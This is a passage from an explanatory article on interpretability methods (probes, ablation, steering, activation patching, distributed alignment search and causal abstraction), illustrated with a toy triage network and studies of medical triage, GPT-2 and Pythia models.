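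A linear probe on the model's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Basu and colleagues use the term *knowledge-action gap* for the difference between what a probe can read and what the model does.

Basu and colleagues tried to close the gap with four kinds of intervention. One needed a different model, Steerling-8B, which was designed to compute through 33,732 named medical concepts. They report how many missed hazards each intervention fixed and how many correct detections it broke.

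| Intervention | Misses fixed | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off 20 hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting 20 sparse-autoencoder components to their average in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activity at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting activity at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling result looks like noise. Switching off random concepts turned 26 misses into detections and 29 detections into misses, and it would be strange if switching off hazard concepts really helped the model detect hazards. On a scale from 0 to 1, 99.92 per cent of the concept activations were below 0.01, so the named concepts probably contributed little to the model's answers.

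The last two interventions are nearly the same operation, one layer apart. Each adds the direction that leads from the average activity on missed hazards to the average on detected ones. At strength 1, both fixed as many cases as they broke. At strength 5, the layer-23 direction fixed 10 more cases than it broke, while a random direction fixed three and broke nine, so the layer-23 direction does seem to have a specific effect. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

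Even the best result may be inflated, because Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. Their comparison also leaves out the benign cases, so it does not test whether pushing the model towards "urgent" fixes misses simply by making it raise more alarms about everyone.

The sparse autoencoder was a weak test of its method. It learned 16,384 components from only 62,662 activations, fewer than four per component. On average 1,455 components were active at once, compared with typically tens or hundreds in well-known sparse autoencoders for language models. Nearly a quarter of the components were statistically associated with hazards, which suggests that few were specific to hazards. Basu and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to later layers compensating for the change. But routing activity through an imperfect autoencoder usually changes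 a few answers by itself, and here even the random control changed none, so the experiment may have had a fault.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, and notes that prompting and further training often steer models better than methods based on their internals. The four interventions do poorly by that standard. But a failed correction doesn't show that a model ignores a concept, because the intervention may have been too crude.

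### How much of the gap is real

The 400 cases came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The hazards were very unevenly distributed:

| | Written by a physician | Real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 132 | 12 |
| Benign | 68 | 188 |

A probe that recognised only the source, and called everything written by the physician a hazard, would correctly classify 92 per cent of hazards and 73 per cent of benign cases. Its AUROC would be about 83 per cent, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no score is the average of these two figures. So the probe could achieve most of the 98.2 per cent AUROC without any medical information.

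In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used probes that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed information about the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response. But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing information about the source also removed information about the type. The experiment therefore shows that the original design couldn't separate type from source, but it doesn't establish that the model fails to represent types of reasoning.

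The obvious remedy for the triage study is to test the probe within each source, and Basu and colleagues do not report this. But their figures imply a minimum. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case, and an AUROC of 98.2 per cent means that the probe put about 680 of them in the wrong order. Only 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs lie entirely within the physician's cases. Even if all 680 errors were among these, the probe would order 92 per cent of them correctly. The source therefore can't explain the whole result. For the real messages, with 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs, the same argument guarantees only 70 per cent. (It assumes a single AUROC over all cases. An average over the five rounds of testing would make the minimums approximate.)

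*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a direct control. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly when researchers transplant them. States from early in the chain tend to help more, so a probe could predict better than chance by learning only where a state came from. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and retrained the probes. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. For triage, shuffling hazard labels within each source would provide the same control.

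The probe may also be detecting little more than vocabulary. It reached an AUROC of 96.4 per cent using activity averaged over all the words in a case, taken from the model's earliest layer, where the model has done little to combine the words. Terms like "overdose" may therefore provide most of the signal. If so, the gap is partly between a good word-based classifier and a model that writes advice, and "knowledge" overstates what the probe found.

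The figure for the model's behaviour is doubtful too. The program that searched its answers missed recommendations such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search showed that the model caught 105 of the 144 hazards (73 per cent), so about 40 of the 79 "misses" that the interventions tried to fix were probably not misses. Basu and colleagues say this doesn't bias their estimates because the same program judged answers before and after each intervention. That is true of the before-and-after comparison, but a method can't correct a decision that was already right. The model still failed to recommend urgent action for 39 hazards, so a gap remains, but it is much smaller than the original figures suggest.

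Other experiments find gaps between what a probe can read and what the model answers in settings where such shortcuts are less available. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs each question about whether one thing causes another with its reverse, which uses the same words. A probe could read the causal direction even though the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value in 73.9 per cent of trials on which the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing.

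Something as simple as a misplaced threshold can cause this kind of gap. If the toy network's score were *h*₁ + *h*₃ + 0.5, the network would classify every patient as urgent. Its decisions would not show whether a patient has chest pain, even though chest pain would still fully determine the score, which would be 2.5 for patients who have it and 0.5 for those who don't.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found almost exactly this in a small language model. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered yes every time, though half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But the model's own preference for "yes" over "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the threshold on that preference raised the model's accuracy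 from 50 to 81 per cent. In a model about 13 times larger, the probe's advantage over the model's preference shrank to 0.008. The signal was close to chance in the first few layers and built up towards the middle of the network, so vocabulary is a much less plausible explanation here than in the triage study.

Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with the model's own output scores before concluding that the model has hidden knowledge. If the output scores do as well as the probe, the threshold applied to those scores is at fault. If only the probe does well, the later layers are failing to pass the information on. Basu and colleagues found that the model ranked words such as "911" and "ambulance" very low as its next word. But written advice rarely begins with "911", so the low ranking is weak evidence about the model's preference for an urgent recommendation.

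### Neither size nor a good match measures use

The four interventions also did not include the most direct experiment, which would have been to remove the direction that the hazard probe had found or to push activity along it. The layer-23 direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 (an angle of 60 degrees) with the direction from benign cases to hazards.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this kind of test on a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When the model was instructed to answer deceptively, removing the probe's whole direction changed its answer, "True" or "False", for 18.1 per cent of statements. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which components carried the effect. Removing the 16 components most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed only 6.8 per cent of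 answers. Removing 16 components that both matched the probe and strongly affected the model's output changed 12.1 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 0.7 per cent.

A component's contribution to the probe is its strength multiplied by its alignment with the probe, but the first ranking ignored strength. When Tiwari and colleagues took both into account, 16 components changed 17.6 per cent of answers. An expert who defined "truth" using only the best-matching directions would therefore spend most of the effort on components with little influence. In one test, removing influential components changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and made the answers less accurate overall, so "evidence for answering True" describes the components' role better than "honesty".

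A concept can account for most of the variation in a layer and still have no more influence on the next layer than another concept. Suppose one unit represents an easy concept as +3 or −3, and another represents a hard concept as +1 or −1, with each value equally common. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy concept accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. If the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1/3 and the second by 1, the two concepts have equal influence, because each contributes +1 or −1 to its own output.

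Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that ordinary training produces such differences. They gave small networks lists of 32 zeros and ones and trained them to produce two outputs. The easy one copied a particular input. The hard one reported whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned both perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the activity just before the output each concept could account for:

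*R*² = 1 − mean ‖*a* − *â*‖² / mean ‖*a*‖²

Here *a* is the layer's activity minus its average, and *â* is the best linear prediction of *a* from the concept alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy concept explained over 50 per cent of the variation and the hard one about 5 per cent.

Easy concepts take up more of a network's activity than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. Training the hard concept first narrowed the difference but did not remove it. A network can also compute a hard concept in several ways, so it may spread its activity over many directions. Concepts present in only 10 per cent of the examples also took up less of the activity than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

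To confirm that both representations mattered, the 2024 experiments pushed activity along each one. This could reverse every answer about that concept without changing the answers about the other. The hard concept needed a smaller push, which is consistent with the example, where reversing the ±3 unit takes a change of 6 and reversing the ±1 unit takes a change of 2.

This is a problem for methods that search for concepts by how much variation they cause. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still got the easy concept right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. They warn that sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because large variations count most in the reconstruction error. This would add to the risk that a concept that decides only a few cases gets no component of its own.

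The bias has no simple correction because its direction varies. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some training settings slightly favoured the hard concept in the binary task.

### What a readable concept is still good for

Concepts that are easy to read often do affect a model's output. Part of speech and names affected BERT's output, the truth direction affected Gemma's, and the easy concept fully controlled its own output in the small networks. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about their own results in the 2025 paper. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers understand the prominent concepts correctly but mistake them for the whole system. A doctor choosing which of 2,000 labelled components to test first would therefore do well to start with the ones that probes read easily, but should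 go on to test others.

If a probe does no better than guessing, it is reasonable to assume that the network isn't using the information. Elazar and colleagues argue that it can't be, but this doesn't hold for every format. Homomorphic encryption, for example, makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use information that looks meaningless at every step. Training seems unlikely to produce anything like this, but it is more plausible that a network uses information that a linear probe can't detect.

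The best use of a probe may be as a warning, which works even if the network ignores the concept. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answer unchanged and sending the case to a person when the probe detects a hazard. Suppose such a monitor caught 90 per cent of hazards and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of benign cases. On the 200 real messages, it would flag about 11 hazards and 19 benign cases. That might be acceptable if a nurse reviews each flagged message, though the probe's accuracy on real messages is the least certain part of the study. A hospital should also try an ordinary text classifier, since the probe did almost as well in the earliest layer as in the best one.

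Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that probes could detect corrupted information in multi-step arithmetic almost perfectly, but that these detections did not predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. Responding to a detection by prompting the model again or replacing the suspect value spoiled correct solutions about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Another method, which generates alternative continuations and picks one, corrected four answers and spoiled none in Llama-3.1-8B, but four cases are too few to base a safety system on.

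## Testing a concept's role by intervening on it

A probe leaves the network unchanged, so to learn what a concept does in a decision, researchers have to change the network's activity and record what happens to the output. There are four main ways to do this, and the toy triage network illustrates what each can prove. In that network, *h*₁ and *h*₃ both hold chest pain (*C*), *h*₂ holds fever (*F*), and the score is *h*₁ + *h*₃ − 0.5.

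### Removing, pushing and copying

*Ablation* removes a representation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Setting *h*₂ to zero changes no decision, which correctly indicates that fever has no role. But setting *h*₁ to zero changes no decision either. The output for a patient with chest pain drops from 1.5 to 0.5, which is still positive, and the output for everyone else stays at −0.5. The same happens with *h*₃. Chest pain alone determines this network's decisions, but ablation reveals its role only when researchers remove *h*₁ and *h*₃ together. A null result therefore means that the network can make the same decisions without that representation, but the concept may still matter.

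A positive result needs a control, usually removing the same number of random directions, as in the BERT experiments. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a control for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which added two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Removing two dimensions that seemed to hold the "carry the one" step lowered accuracy to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at an average of 99.12 per cent (± 0.13) over ten trials. The model may use the supposed carry dimensions slightly, but it doesn't depend on them to carry.

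The measured effect can also depend on the replacement value. Setting *h*₁ and *h*₃ to zero makes the toy network classify everyone as not urgent, while setting both to their average of 0.5 makes it classify everyone as urgent. Someone who only counted how many urgent patients became non-urgent would find a large effect in the first case and none in the second. Researchers should instead measure whether the decision still depends on chest pain, which it doesn't in either case.

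*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activity instead of removing anything:

*a*′ = *a* + α*v*

Researchers vary α and record the score as well as the decision, since a small push may not cross the threshold. Adding 1 to *h*₁ makes a patient without chest pain urgent, so steering reveals the role that ablating *h*₁ missed. Adding any amount to *h*₂ has no effect, which is good evidence that the rest of the network does not use that unit. Steering needs two controls. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much effect any push of that size would have. Steering along the direction of an unrelated concept, such as "arrived by ambulance", shows whether the effect is specific to the concept being tested.

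Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the network normally uses that direction to represent the concept. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that a probe's direction might happen to steer an output unrelated to the probe's concept. They also found directions in Llama-3.1-8B that shift the answer to a sum by a fixed amount, a concept that researchers would be unlikely to look for.

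*Activation patching* copies part of a model's activity on one input into its processing of another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. Researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activity with the stored activity. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

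The direction of copying affects the result. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activity from a case that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. In the toy network, copying *h*₁ from a patient with chest pain into one without gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the second patient becomes urgent and *h*₁ is sufficient. The reverse copy gives 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the patient with chest pain stays urgent and *h*₁ isn't necessary.

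Bereska and Gavves compare the two situations to logic gates. The toy network is an OR gate, because either copy of chest pain is enough. If its formula were *h*₁ + *h*₃ − 1.5, it would be an AND gate, but its decision for each patient would stay the same. *h*₁ would then be necessary but not sufficient. Researchers who copied in only one direction would miss *h*₁ in one of these two networks, so they should copy in both directions. They should also copy from a patient who has the same symptom but differs in other ways, which should not change the decision.

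### From an effect to a prediction

Many researchers also call activation patching *interchange intervention*. It is a stronger test when they have a complete hypothesis to compare the results with. They write the hypothesis as a small program or set of rules, make the same swap in the rules and in the network, and check whether the outputs match. The rules predict a definite output for every swap, so an effect in roughly the right direction is no longer enough.

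If the predictions are always right, the rules are a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition, which in simplified notation is

τ(run *N* with change *i*) = run *R* with change ω(*i*)

*N* is the network and *R* is the set of rules. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the rules' variables, and ω gives the change to the rules that matches change *i* to the network. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the state first and then making the matching change to the rules.

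*Interchange-intervention accuracy* measures how close a hypothesis comes to this. Researchers take many pairs of inputs, called the base and the source. They run the base, replace one variable with its value from the source, and count how often the network and the rules agree:

accuracy = pairs with matching outputs / all pairs

Two symptoms give four kinds of patient and so 16 pairs, all equally likely here. One hypothesis is "urgent if *F*", with *F* tied to *h*₂. After a swap, the rule's answer depends on the source patient's fever, but the network's answer still depends on the base patient's chest pain, because the network does not use *h*₂. The two answers agree for eight of the 16 pairs, or 50 per cent, which is the rate expected from guessing.

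The hypothesis "urgent if *C*" is correct, but the score depends on where researchers look for *C*. If they tie it to *h*₁ alone, *h*₃ keeps its value from the base patient:

| Base has chest pain | Source has chest pain | Score after swapping *h*₁ | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 | not urgent | not urgent |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | urgent | urgent |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | urgent | not urgent |
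| Yes | Yes | 1.5 | urgent | urgent |

Each row stands for four pairs, because fever makes no difference. Accuracy is 75 per cent, and all the errors occur when chest pain should disappear, which suggests that another copy of it exists. If researchers tie *C* to both *h*₁ and *h*₃, the swap replaces both copies and accuracy rises to 100 per cent.

This test handles correlated symptoms better than a probe does, but not perfectly. In the earlier group of 100 patients, 80 had either both symptoms or neither. "Urgent if *F*" tied to *h*₂ still scores 50 per cent on pairs from this group, because one patient's fever is unrelated to another patient's chest pain. But if a researcher wrongly ties fever to *h*₁ and *h*₃, the swap transfers the source patient's chest pain. That matches the same patient's fever 80 per cent of the time, so the false rule scores 80 per cent. If every source patient had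 exactly one of the two symptoms, the same rule would score zero.

*PLOT* (2026) points out that a high score also covers only the swaps researchers tried, and does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

### Learning which direction to swap

In a real network, a concept rarely has units of its own. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses training to find the direction, or the few directions, that researchers should swap. It rotates the layer's activity into new coordinates, swaps some of them between base and source, and rotates the result back. For a single direction *v* of length 1, this amounts to

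*a*′ = *a*_base + (*v · a*_source − *v · a*_base) *v*

Training adjusts *v* to minimise the average of −log *p*(*y*), while the network and the rules stay fixed. Here *y* is the output the rules give after the matching swap, and *p*(*y*) is the probability the network gives it. In the toy network, DAS could find *v* = (1, 0, 1)/√2. Swapping along this direction replaces *h*₁ and *h*₃ together and leaves *h*₂ unchanged.

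*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and tested it on two tasks. The first was a puzzle, also used with children and chimpanzees, of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. An obvious solution is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that no set of individual units corresponded to these intermediate results, but a rotation of the layer revealed them. The second task was to judge whether one word entails another, and DAS again found a perfect match. But the supposed representation of entailment could be split further into representations of which words were present, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the network treats an expert's concept as a single thing.

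Researchers originally had to choose the number of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this as well.

### Backup copies and abnormal activity

The second copy of chest pain in the toy network is always active. Language models can also have backups that become active only when another component is missing, so an ordinary run would not reveal them. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which later components took over after researchers ablated an earlier one.

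Backups may be one reason a good match between components and activity is a poor guide to influence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared how well components from sparse autoencoders matched a model's activity with the effect of ablating them. Components with an above-median match were only about 8 per cent more likely to have an above-median effect.

The typical sign of a backup is that copying a representation into the network produces the behaviour, but removing the representation doesn't stop the behaviour. Researchers can then remove the representation and its suspected backups together. But 2,000 components form almost two million pairs, so researchers need some idea of which ones to test.

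Interventions can also push activity outside its normal range, where the network's response may reveal little about how it usually works. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that setting a component to zero inherently does this. Strong steering also pushes activity out of range. To make the network classify a patient with chest pain as non-urgent by changing *h*₁ alone, researchers would have to lower *h*₁ to −0.5, although it is never below 0 for a real patient.

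Copying values from real inputs helps only partly. If *h*₁ comes from a patient with chest pain and *h*₃ from one without, each value is normal but the combination (1, 0) never occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures of this kind from pernicious ones, which activate normally unused routes. Researchers can detect departures by comparing both single values and combinations of values in the changed activity with those from real inputs.

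### The "interpretability illusion"

Makelov and colleagues argued that DAS can find a direction that works only because it opens such a route. They illustrated this with a network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero. The third carries *x* to the output.

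Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and researchers swap along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received a 5. But the third unit hasn't changed. The swap used a difference in the first unit, which is disconnected, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

They found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small. It had to finish short texts in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands milk to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model relies partly on whether that name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this position signal in two places. One was the eighth layer's MLP, a block of 3,072 units that passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions in its activity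 have no effect. The other was the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name (on a logarithmic scale) disappeared, and how often the model preferred the wrong name.

| Activity swapped | Preference lost | Wrong name won |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
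| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, but most of this effect vanished without the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream had almost as large an effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues consider this direction a faithful representation of position.

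Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they say that the supposed illusions reflect how networks arrange information. Inputs make activity vary in many directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid directions that later layers ignore. A good representation can therefore have a disconnected part.

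Wu and colleagues tried to show that even a working unit would count as an illusion under Makelov's test. They used the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees does the copying. Part of its direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output, because a change in *h*₃ can cancel a change in 2*h*₂. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. But it gives 1.8 only because Wu and colleagues left the shortened direction at less than length 1. Swaps along a direction normally require length 1, and rescaling the direction to that length gives 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the two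 directions' roles.

The dispute about GPT-2 is more relevant to real models. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure because the direction it found reverses only 4.2 per cent of answers. They also object to measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name is lost, because a drop in that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a loss of about 50 per cent even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the same signal, so a component can matter without reversing an answer by itself.

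Copying the entire MLP transferred none of the position signal and even slightly strengthened the right answer. This result, in the first row of the table, is more informative than either argument. Whatever we call the learned direction, a readable model that placed "name position" in this block would include a step that the block doesn't normally perform.

### When a part does more than the whole

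Even the direction in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues accept removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, more than the 123.6 per cent for the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole that contains it. Let Δ be the difference between the source's activity and the base's, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the change in output for a small change in each unit. To a first approximation, the effects are

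whole swap: *w* · Δ

swap along a direction *d* of length 1: (*w · d*)(*d* · Δ)

The effects of swapping along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole swap. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the others together have a negative effect. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), the whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. In the simplest form of the interpretability illusion, *w* = (0, 1), and the whole swap has no effect but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

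The usual DAS loss rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 language models at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. The effect DAS learned was larger than this true effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of a model and a task. The median learned effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the true one, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to target the true effect instead of the largest one, the learned effect was typically within about 3 per cent of the true one.

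Deeper inside six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At one word of a film review, copying the whole state produced 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the review, while the direction DAS learned produced 86 per cent. Much of the excess arose because the learned direction increased later layers' attention to that word. At about 4,300 places, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The learned directions mostly had small effects there, with a median of 4 per cent.

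Copying the whole state requires no training, so it makes a good reference for any learned direction. If intervening on the direction has a much larger effect than copying the whole state, the difference probably comes from the search for that direction. But this check covers only one place in the network, or two when researchers combine them, so it doesn't rule out backups elsewhere.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

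DAS assumes that a concept corresponds to one or more directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation between activity and variables can be any reversible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm for the same task. A perfect score would then provide no information about how the network works.

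Their proof has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers to begin with.

None of these is very demanding. They work because activity that differs for every input identifies the input. A complex enough translation can recover the input from the activity, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, and, after the swap, produce activity that leads to the required output.

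The toy triage network is small enough to show this. Suppose a rule uses an intermediate variable *X*, which is 1 if the patient has exactly one of chest pain and fever. The rule classifies the patient as urgent if exactly one of *X* and *F* (fever) is 1. It gives the right decision for all four kinds of patient because the two uses of fever cancel out. But the network never calculates *X*, and its decisions don't depend on fever.

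A non-linear translation can nevertheless convert the activity (*C*, *F*, *C*) into *X* and *F*, swap *X*, and convert the result back. Suppose the base patient has neither symptom and the source patient has only a fever. Then *X* becomes 1 while *F* stays 0, and the only activity that fits these values is (1, 0, 1), which represents a patient with chest pain. The network therefore classifies the base patient as urgent, as the strange rule predicts, although neither patient has chest pain. The network's output matches the rule's prediction for all 16 pairs, so the strange rule scores 100 per cent, the same as "urgent if *C*".

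No linear swap could do this, because a linear swap adds the effects of the two symptoms. For a base patient with neither symptom, chest pain alone and fever alone would each have to add more than 0.5 to the score, while both together would have to add no more than 0.5.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such translations. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a version of the task with the two names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet a non-linear translation matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. These untrained models don't meet the last condition of the proof, so the translation must have supplied much of the computation. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

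In a small network trained on the puzzle with two pairs, linear translations worked well in early layers but much worse in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network performed each step, but it disappeared with non-linear translations. Accuracy on an untrained version of this network exceeded 80 per cent. However, one algorithm, which simply stored the first object, stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of translation tested.

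### What the replies establish

The simplest reply is to allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable for people with reason to believe that the network stores the relevant concepts linearly, but admit that they can't justify the restriction formally. A linear search would also miss non-linear representations, for which there is growing evidence, at least in small networks.

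Linear translations are not completely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained one on a deliberately absurd rule, in which sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". The model they used, Pythia-1b, has no such rule, but it has one direction that separates men from women and another that changes the verb from singular to plural. A linear translation can join the two, so that swapping "gender" changes the verb. They call this a *parasite feature* and prove that one exists whenever the two directions exist and separate the cases clearly enough. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case, in which one direction has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive.

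The "carry the one" dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B seem to be another example. A plain rotation failed to find the carry step, but a slightly more flexible linear translation succeeded. When the researchers varied the activity in these two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. In noun-verb agreement, which is a genuine case, a single direction could both separate the inputs and change the output. Removing the two carry dimensions barely reduced accuracy, which supports the same conclusion, but the researchers note that a backup could also explain this result, so the ablation isn't conclusive alone.

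Geiger and colleagues give a different answer. They accept the 2025 proof and its consequence that, with unrestricted translations, a network implements every algorithm that meets the conditions. They consider this a legitimate, minimal sense of "implements", because the translation lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But it may lack explanatory value. People want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in situations they haven't yet observed, and most translations are useless for that.

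Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows in place of faces. If it doesn't, the child's concept of sameness was narrower than the explanation implied. Similarly, "urgent if *C*" predicts that a patient whose chest pain is described in new words will be urgent, provided that *h*₁ and *h*₃ respond to those words. The strange rule needs a translation tailored to four patterns of activity that doesn't cover a fifth.

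Some of the evidence supports this standard. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' non-linear translation had low accuracy when they tested it on names that weren't in its training data. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

But success on new examples isn't enough if they resemble the old ones. The non-linear translations did generalise to new inputs of the same kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that inflated effects persisted on unseen prompts in 223 of 224 cases where a direction could exceed the true effect. The excess often disappeared only when the new examples had a different template or grammatical construction. Test cases for a triage model should therefore come from another hospital or use a different style of record,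 because a random sample from the original data would be too easy.

This answers only part of the objection. Nobody has a general rule for which translations to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between systems and tasks. Two sets of rules could also predict new cases equally well while describing different intermediate steps. That would matter more to a hospital that wants to know which step to repair than to one that wants reliable predictions.

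*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that DAS requires researchers to write down an algorithm before they have studied the model, which limits it to tasks that someone can specify completely. An expert who is going to write triage rules anyway can treat a first draft as the hypothesis, test it with swaps, and revise it where the results don't match its predictions. Such a draft is much harder to write for a general language model, whose tasks are rarely specified in full.

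## Studies that trace named concepts to choices and plans

Games have fixed rules, so researchers can exactly define a concept such as "a box will leave this square to the right" and check it against what happens next. Some of the most complete attempts to trace a named concept to a decision therefore use game-playing networks. In 2026, Anthropic published two large studies attempting something similar in its language models, where definitions are looser and the range of possible outputs is far wider.

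### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a model of how boxes move. Networks of this kind solve more levels when they get extra time before acting, which looks like planning, but complicated habits could produce the same behaviour.

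The researchers started with two concepts that a planner might use, each defined for every square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended.

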